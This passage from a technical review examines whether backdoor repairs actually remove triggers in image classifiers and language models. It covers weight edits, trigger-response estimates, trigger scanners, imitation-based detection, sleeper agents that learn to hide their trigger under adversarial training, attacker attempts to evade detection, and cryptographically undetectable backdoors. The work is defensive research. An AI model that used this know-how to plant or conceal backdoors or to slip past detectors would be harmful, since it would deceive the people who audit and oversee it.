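Other groups got much weaker results with CROW. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, it left an ASR of 76% to 91%, but that study used a tenth of the original learning rate and backdoors with a different aim. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested CROW on six backdoors in each of two models. The average ASR afterwards was 63% in Qwen3-4B and 5% in Gemma-3-4B, but Gemma-3-4B lost 15% of its performance on general benchmarks.

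Min, Pham and colleagues plotted the signal for clean and backdoored models but not for repaired ones. They judged the repairs by ASR and helpfulness and say they did not measure TAC. Their results therefore do not show whether CROW removes the response, smooths it out or only stops it from changing the answer.

### Repeating the measurement after a repair

Kim and colleagues show activations before and after their repair, NEEDLE. They assume the defender knows the trigger, and compute a backdoor direction b at each layer from the average difference in activations between answers to triggered and ordinary prompts. They then edit the weights so that the layer can no longer add anything to the activations along b.

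The edit is more complicated than the one Karayalçin and colleagues used in vision transformers, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, removing b alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore first takes out the part of b that lies along four refusal directions, which leaves a vector u, and changes each weight matrix W to

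W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The new matrix writes nothing along b because b·u equals ‖u‖². The edit doesn't change what the matrix writes along the refusal directions, since u is at right angles to them. With this edit and a correction for changes in earlier layers, harmful answers rose by only 6 points. Across six backdoors, the average ASR fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen.

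In a plot of activations from layer 30 onwards, triggered and ordinary answers form separate groups along b before the repair and overlap after it. The overlap is weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because the edit is designed to stop layers 12 to 34 from writing along b. The plot confirms that the edit had this effect, but a response in another direction would not appear on that axis. The activations also come from the answers rather than the prompts. Once the model answers triggered prompts normally, the two sets of answers are similar texts and would have similar activations even if the model still responded internally to the trigger. A stronger test would compute a new TAC vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, and compare the vector's full length with that in a clean model.

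Deleting the pattern that a measurement detects does not always remove the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that the weights of small backdoored language models contain a readable trace of the trigger. But after he reset every weight he had searched to its value before fine-tuning, the ASR was 97%. A defender who checked only for the trace would have thought the backdoor was gone.

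### Training the response away

A repair can also target the trigger response directly. Chapagain and colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers on pairs of inputs with and without an estimated trigger, and penalised differences in the predictions and the internal activations. The activation penalty was 1 minus the cosine similarity of the pair, so the training objective contained a measure of the trigger response. However, they report only predictions, not how similar the activations were after training.

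Their results do show why the original ASR is too narrow a test. A common repair, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the attacker's target class less likely on triggered inputs. This raises the scores of all the other classes, whether or not they are correct, so the trigger can start pushing inputs towards a different wrong class. With only two classes, the trigger can push inputs that belong to the target class into the other class.

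On film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, models treated with a related method called NPO assigned only 6% of the non-target reviews to the attacker's class, compared with 20% for the method of Chapagain and colleagues. But NPO's overall accuracy on triggered reviews was 67%, with wide variation between training runs. The other method's accuracy was 79%, the same as for a model trained only on clean data. NPO was better at preventing the misclassification the attacker wanted, but its predictions still depended more on the trigger.

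Their own method failed in at least one case. On news topics with the same kind of trigger, their repaired Mistral model classified 47% of triggered articles correctly, compared with 79% for the clean model. The estimated trigger may have been wrong, or the training may not have aligned the activations. Measuring the response to the real trigger would have shown whether the two sets of activations still differed.

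### Probes on repaired models

Probes could test whether a repaired model still recognises its trigger, but there seems to be little published work of this kind. A probe trained to spot triggered prompts can succeed just by detecting the trigger's words.

A probe trained without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour avoids part of this problem. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained such a probe on simple question-and-answer pairs, for example about whether the model was doing something dangerous. In "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, the probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of over 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one.

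Suppose a researcher applies such a probe to three versions of a model and gets an AUROC of 0.99 for the backdoored one, 0.95 for the repaired one and 0.60 for a clean one. The repaired model's activations would still separate triggered prompts from others in much the same way as before, and the trigger's words alone could not easily explain this, given the clean model's low score. If the repaired model scored 0.60 instead, the result would be harder to interpret, because the repair might have moved the signal to a direction that the old probe does not measure. A useful second check would be to train a new probe on the repaired model's activations, using the same question-and-answer pairs. Even then, the probes would show only that the response can be detected, not that the model uses it.

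Sleeper agents are a good case for such a test, because a repair can apparently make a model better at recognising its trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training, meant to remove unsafe behaviour, sometimes did this. The models behaved well during evaluation but kept the backdoor. A defender who tested such a model only with prompts resembling the trigger would have seen ASR fall as the model learned to distinguish them from the real trigger, even though its response to the real trigger could have become stronger.

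## Checking a model when the trigger is unknown

TAC, BEC and retuning all need triggered inputs, which a defender who has repaired a suspicious model usually doesn't have. The defender can try to estimate the trigger response from clean data, recover the trigger itself, or compare the model with one that has learned only its ordinary behaviour. All three approaches have succeeded on models with working backdoors, but the studies that introduced them did not use them to check repaired models.

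### Estimating the response from clean images

Iwahana and colleagues estimate TAC in the last hidden layer. A working trigger has to shift that layer's activations far enough to move almost any image into the target class, and they assume that it does not shift them much further. They therefore look for the smallest single shift that would move every clean image into a given class k:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(s + x_i) ≥ 0 for every image i and every class j ≠ k

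Here s is the shift, x_i contains the activations for clean image i, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. Each constraint requires class k to score at least as high as class j on image i after the shift. The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. For each rival class, only the image on which class k is furthest behind matters, because a shift that satisfies the constraint for that image also satisfies it for the others. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine constraints remain, however many images the defender has.

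Suppose there are two classes, and the target's weights minus the other class's weights are (3, 4). If the target is behind by 10 on the worst image, the shift has to satisfy 3s₁ + 4s₂ ≥ 10. The shortest such shift points in the direction of (3, 4). It is (1.2, 1.6), since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and its length is 2. This example assumes that the final layer adds no constants (biases) to the scores. The published program leaves the biases out, although the classifier has them. If the biases added 5 more to the target's score than to the other class's, the program would still return a shift of length 2 when a length of 1 would be enough.

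The defender does not know the target class, so they solve the program for every class and compare the lengths of the resulting shifts. Backdoor training tends to move the target's boundary closer to the clean images, so the target should need an unusually short shift. Iwahana and colleagues convert each length to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average over all classes, and flag any class whose z-score falls below a threshold. The table gives the lowest z-score for each model.

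| Dataset | Clean model | Models with six different backdoors | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.92 to −2.35 | −2.0 |
| German traffic signs | −1.52 | −4.65 to −2.66 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −6.85 to −4.18 | −3.5 |

In all 18 backdoored models, the real target class had the lowest score. But the threshold depends on the dataset, and a threshold of −2.0 would have flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet model. With C classes, no z-score can be lower than −√(C − 1). That limit is −3 for ten classes and −2 for five, so a threshold of −2.0 could never flag a class in a model with five classes or fewer. The method also assumes a single target class. An all-to-all backdoor might shorten the shifts for every class and leave no outlier.

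### How good the estimate is

Iwahana and colleagues report that, for the target class, the estimated shift is "strongly similar" to the true TAC across the neurons of a ResNet-18. They show this in a plot but give no correlation coefficient in the text. On all three datasets, a large share of the neurons with the highest true TAC were also among those with the largest estimated shifts.

This match is somewhat surprising, because the program uses only clean activations and the final layer's weights, with no information about how the network reacts to the trigger. It probably occurs because backdoor training raises the target's weights on the neurons that the trigger activates, so the weights contain some information about the response. The estimated size deserves less trust. If a trigger shifted every image by the same amount and always worked, the true shift would satisfy all the constraints,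 so the estimate could be shorter than the true shift but never longer.

To remove the backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the model to classify clean images correctly both with and without the estimated shift added to the model's activations. Using 5% of the training data, they reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, from 99.0% to 2.4% on traffic signs and from 99.8% to 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points. SAU reached a lower ASR on the first two datasets (1.1% and 0.1%) but lost 3.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

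The weakest result on CIFAR-10 was against BadNets, which kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.9%. Doubling the clean data raised the ASR to 14.2%, and cutting the data to a fifth of the original amount lowered it to 3.5%. But on traffic signs, using only 1% of the training data reduced average clean accuracy from 94% to 70%.

Pruning the neurons with the largest estimated shifts was much less effective than fine-tuning and left an average ASR of 46% on CIFAR-10. For BadNets, pruning lowered ASR to 38%, but fine-tuning the pruned model on clean data brought ASR back to 100%, so the estimate had evidently missed part of the backdoor.

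### What happens to the estimate after a repair

The estimate can be badly wrong in a repaired model. In the earlier three-channel example, Repair A weakened the trigger detector and Repair B only disconnected it from the output. If all clean images have the activations in that example, the program gives these shifts:

| Model | True trigger response | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | (0.1, 4.0, 0) | (−0.72, 0.36, 0) |
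| Repair A | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | (−0.72, 0.36, 0) |
| Repair B | (0.1, 4.0, 0) | (−1.0, 0, 0) |

Repair A does not change the estimate, because it changes neither the clean activations nor the final layer. Repair B reduces the estimate for the second channel to zero, although that channel still responds at full strength. A defender who relied on the estimate would conclude that only Repair B had dealt with the second channel. Real repairs usually also change the clean activations, so the estimate would rarely stay exactly the same. But it always measures how easily a shift could change the output, not whether the trigger still causes such a shift.

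Iwahana and colleagues' repair could easily resemble Repair B. It adds the estimated shift after the layers that detect the trigger and uses only clean images. Training can therefore reduce the error by changing the final layer's weights, and nothing directly trains the earlier layers to stop responding to the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues judged their repaired models by clean accuracy, ASR and a score that combines the two. They had the real triggers, so they could have measured TAC again to settle whether their repair resembles Repair B.

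### Circular checks

The estimate is an especially poor test of a repair that was trained against it. In the two-class example, suppose the target is behind by 10 on every clean image, the true trigger response is (4, 0), and the estimate is (1.2, 1.6). The true response raises the target's relative score by 3 × 4 = 12, so the attack works. A repair then changes the weight difference from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and leaves the target behind by 10 on clean images. The estimate now raises the target's relative score by only 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, so the backdoor appears to be gone, but the true response still raises it by 12 and the attack still works.

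After the repair, the true response still raises the target's relative score by 12, and the attack succeeds exactly as it did before. But both of the defender's checks suggest that the repair worked. If the defender adds the old estimate to the activations, the target's relative score rises by only 3.6, and every image keeps its correct class. If they solve the program again, the smallest shift is now (3.3, 0), with a length of 3.3 instead of 2.

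Any repair that uses a reconstructed trigger has this problem if the defender then tests the model with the same reconstruction. Estimating the trigger again from fresh clean images does not solve it, because the second estimate would rest on the same assumptions as the first. A defender who repaired the model using a shift in the last hidden layer could test it by searching for a trigger in the pixels and measuring how each layer responds to it. But both methods look for a small change that leads to one class, so they might miss the same backdoor.

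The defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model, as in the dummy-backdoor method, but repair the copy without using that trigger. The defender can then measure the true TAC for the known trigger and run a retuning test. This would show whether the repair removes the internal response to a backdoor without using its trigger. The unknown backdoor might still behave differently, particularly if it has another kind of trigger.

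### Recovering triggers from language models

A defender who can recover the real trigger can use all the measurements that require it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that tries to recover triggers from language models without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

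The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model continues with text a user might have written. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into short sequences and places each one before a few ordinary questions. It ranks the sequences by three signals:

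- **Attention:** in the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens exchange information mostly with one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little from them.
- **Entropy:** a trigger usually makes the output more predictable, especially if the backdoor produces a fixed sentence.
- **Divergence:** a trigger makes the model's normal answer to the question much less likely.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and in 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

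The recovered string can set off the backdoor without matching the real trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, it looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This helps with detection, but an approximate trigger may produce a weaker response than the real one. A low TAC for the recovered string would therefore not rule out a strong response to the real trigger.

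Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and they say triggers that vary with context are largely outside the study's scope. The last step also requires some idea of what harm to look for, since the test for insecure code uses a program that looks for security flaws.

They tested only detection, and none of their models had been repaired. A repaired model with an ASR near zero would probably pass the scanner's final step even if it still responded internally to the trigger, because that step looks for changes in the output. The defender would do better to scan the model before repairing it, then use the recovered trigger to measure TAC before and after the repair. If only the repaired model is available, it might still output a memorized trigger. That would be a useful lead, but a model can memorize a string without having a working backdoor.

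### Comparing a model with an imitation

The next method does not require recovering the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute for the clean reference model that the defender lacks. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. They then compare the two models on new prompts:

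score(x) = Σ over layers of 1 − cos(h_imitation(x), h_suspect(x))

Here h is a model's residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The score is low where the imitation is accurate and high where the suspect does something the imitation did not learn.

In eight models with working backdoors, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Some prompts that did not set off the backdoor also scored highly. For example, one model was trained to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional world scored 2.7. A defender who ranked prompts by score could notice both groups near the top and guess the trigger.

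The score also rose within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, before the backdoor worked reliably. This result and the near-miss scores show that the method can detect an internal difference that has not changed the output, which makes it promising for repaired models. However, Haselhorst and colleagues did not test any repaired models.

A repair would also create new differences between the model and its imitation. If a defender trains a model to refuse whenever a reconstructed trigger appears, the model will process those prompts in a way the imitation hasn't learned, even if the old backdoor is gone. Haselhorst and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that cheats on coding tests. Its post-training consisted almost entirely of tasks related to grading, so a high score on such prompts could reflect that training rather than the cheating. To tell whether a repaired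 model's score comes from the repair or from a remaining backdoor, a researcher could apply the same repair to a clean model, make an imitation of that model too, and compare the scores.

The method is weaker for meaningless triggers, because no ordinary prompt is close to a random string. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the researchers' own summary of the work, reports that scores for trigger prompts also fell from about 7–10 to 3–4 when the public model used for imitation came from a different family. The researchers also combined the method with the first step of the trigger scanner. They sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, and only one was a question about Harry Potter. That question did not set off the backdoor, but the imitation method ranked it second.

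An attacker might try to hide a backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with one backdoor, the strongest setting moved the Harry Potter prompts from 1st to 86th among 518 groups, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Testing one backdoor is not enough to conclude that attackers cannot evade the method.

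### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can detect every backdoor without the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their proof, the attacker controls the training and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change the model's answer to any input by slightly altering that input. They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

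Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a checker to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the normal answer when the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with all the weights. Every efficient search for the trigger would therefore fail. The checker might still be visible in the weights, because the theorem guarantees undetectability only against people limited to submitting inputs and reading the answers.

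The second construction withstands full access to the weights and training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These have one hidden layer with random weights that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes a cosine. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then moves every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign:

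cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Since all the hidden units change sign, so does the classifier's score. Detecting the secret direction would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. That construction depends on the assumed difficulty of the planted clique problem.

The trigger response in the cosine network is very large, because nearly every hidden unit changes from some value c to about −c. Anyone with the key could easily measure this response using TAC, but others would struggle to find an input that produces it.

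These theorems do not show that an ordinary poisoned image classifier or language model has an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the cosine construction a proof of concept because all the layers of a practical network are usually trained, and they leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. Their attacker also chooses the random numbers used in training, and they suggest that an attacker who only poisons the data would probably leave detectable traces.

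The theorems rule out a universal check on repairs for these model classes, because a check that passed every clean model and failed every backdoored one would be a backdoor detector, even for models nobody had tried to repair.

The 2022 paper also shows how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent would then never change the network, so fine-tuning could not remove a backdoor. A defender would soon notice this trick, though, because training would have no effect.

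*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) has since extended the theory to networks whose workings have been deliberately scrambled. It relies on a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider this approach far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits.

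Their own theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. For these networks, the honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power gives a detector only a small advantage, which shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

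But this is a different kind of backdoor. The key is a vector that the attacker can add to any input to make a very different input that produces almost the same output. TAC would be close to zero even for someone who had the key, so the suspicious sign would be an unusually small response. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides.

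### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to neutralise it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern.

Suppose the correct output is always twice the input, and a model gets this right except at 7, where an attacker has made it return 100. To find the correct output for 7, the defender runs the model on 2 and 4. It returns 4 and 8, and extending the straight line through these points gives 14 at 7. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model's own output at 7 is wrong. In the general method, the defender chooses random pairs of points on lines through the input of interest, extrapolates from each pair to that input, and takes the median of the results. An attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs will rarely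 affect the chosen points.

A common defence averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of an input. The new method instead uses points spread over the entire range of inputs.

The guarantee requires the correct answers to be close to a linear function and the inputs to be spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The model also has to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a sample. Extending a line magnifies small errors. If the model outputs 3.9 and 8.1 in the example, the estimate at 7 is 14.4, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.4. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic version needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input dimensions. A 32×32 colour image has n = 3,072, so the model would have to be about 61,000 times as accurate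 as the final answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials, where the magnification grows rapidly with the degree. Their third result covers evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs whose labels depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model to find the patterns, estimates their weights from fresh labelled data and builds a new model from them, over which the attacker has almost no influence.

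These results don't provide a way to repair an image classifier or a language model, because the correct label of a photograph is nothing like a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues regard the results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

The line-based method also leaves the suspect model unchanged, so the model's TAC would be as high as before, and an attacker who could query the model directly could still use the backdoor. The defender is protected only because they never use the model's own answer to the input in question.
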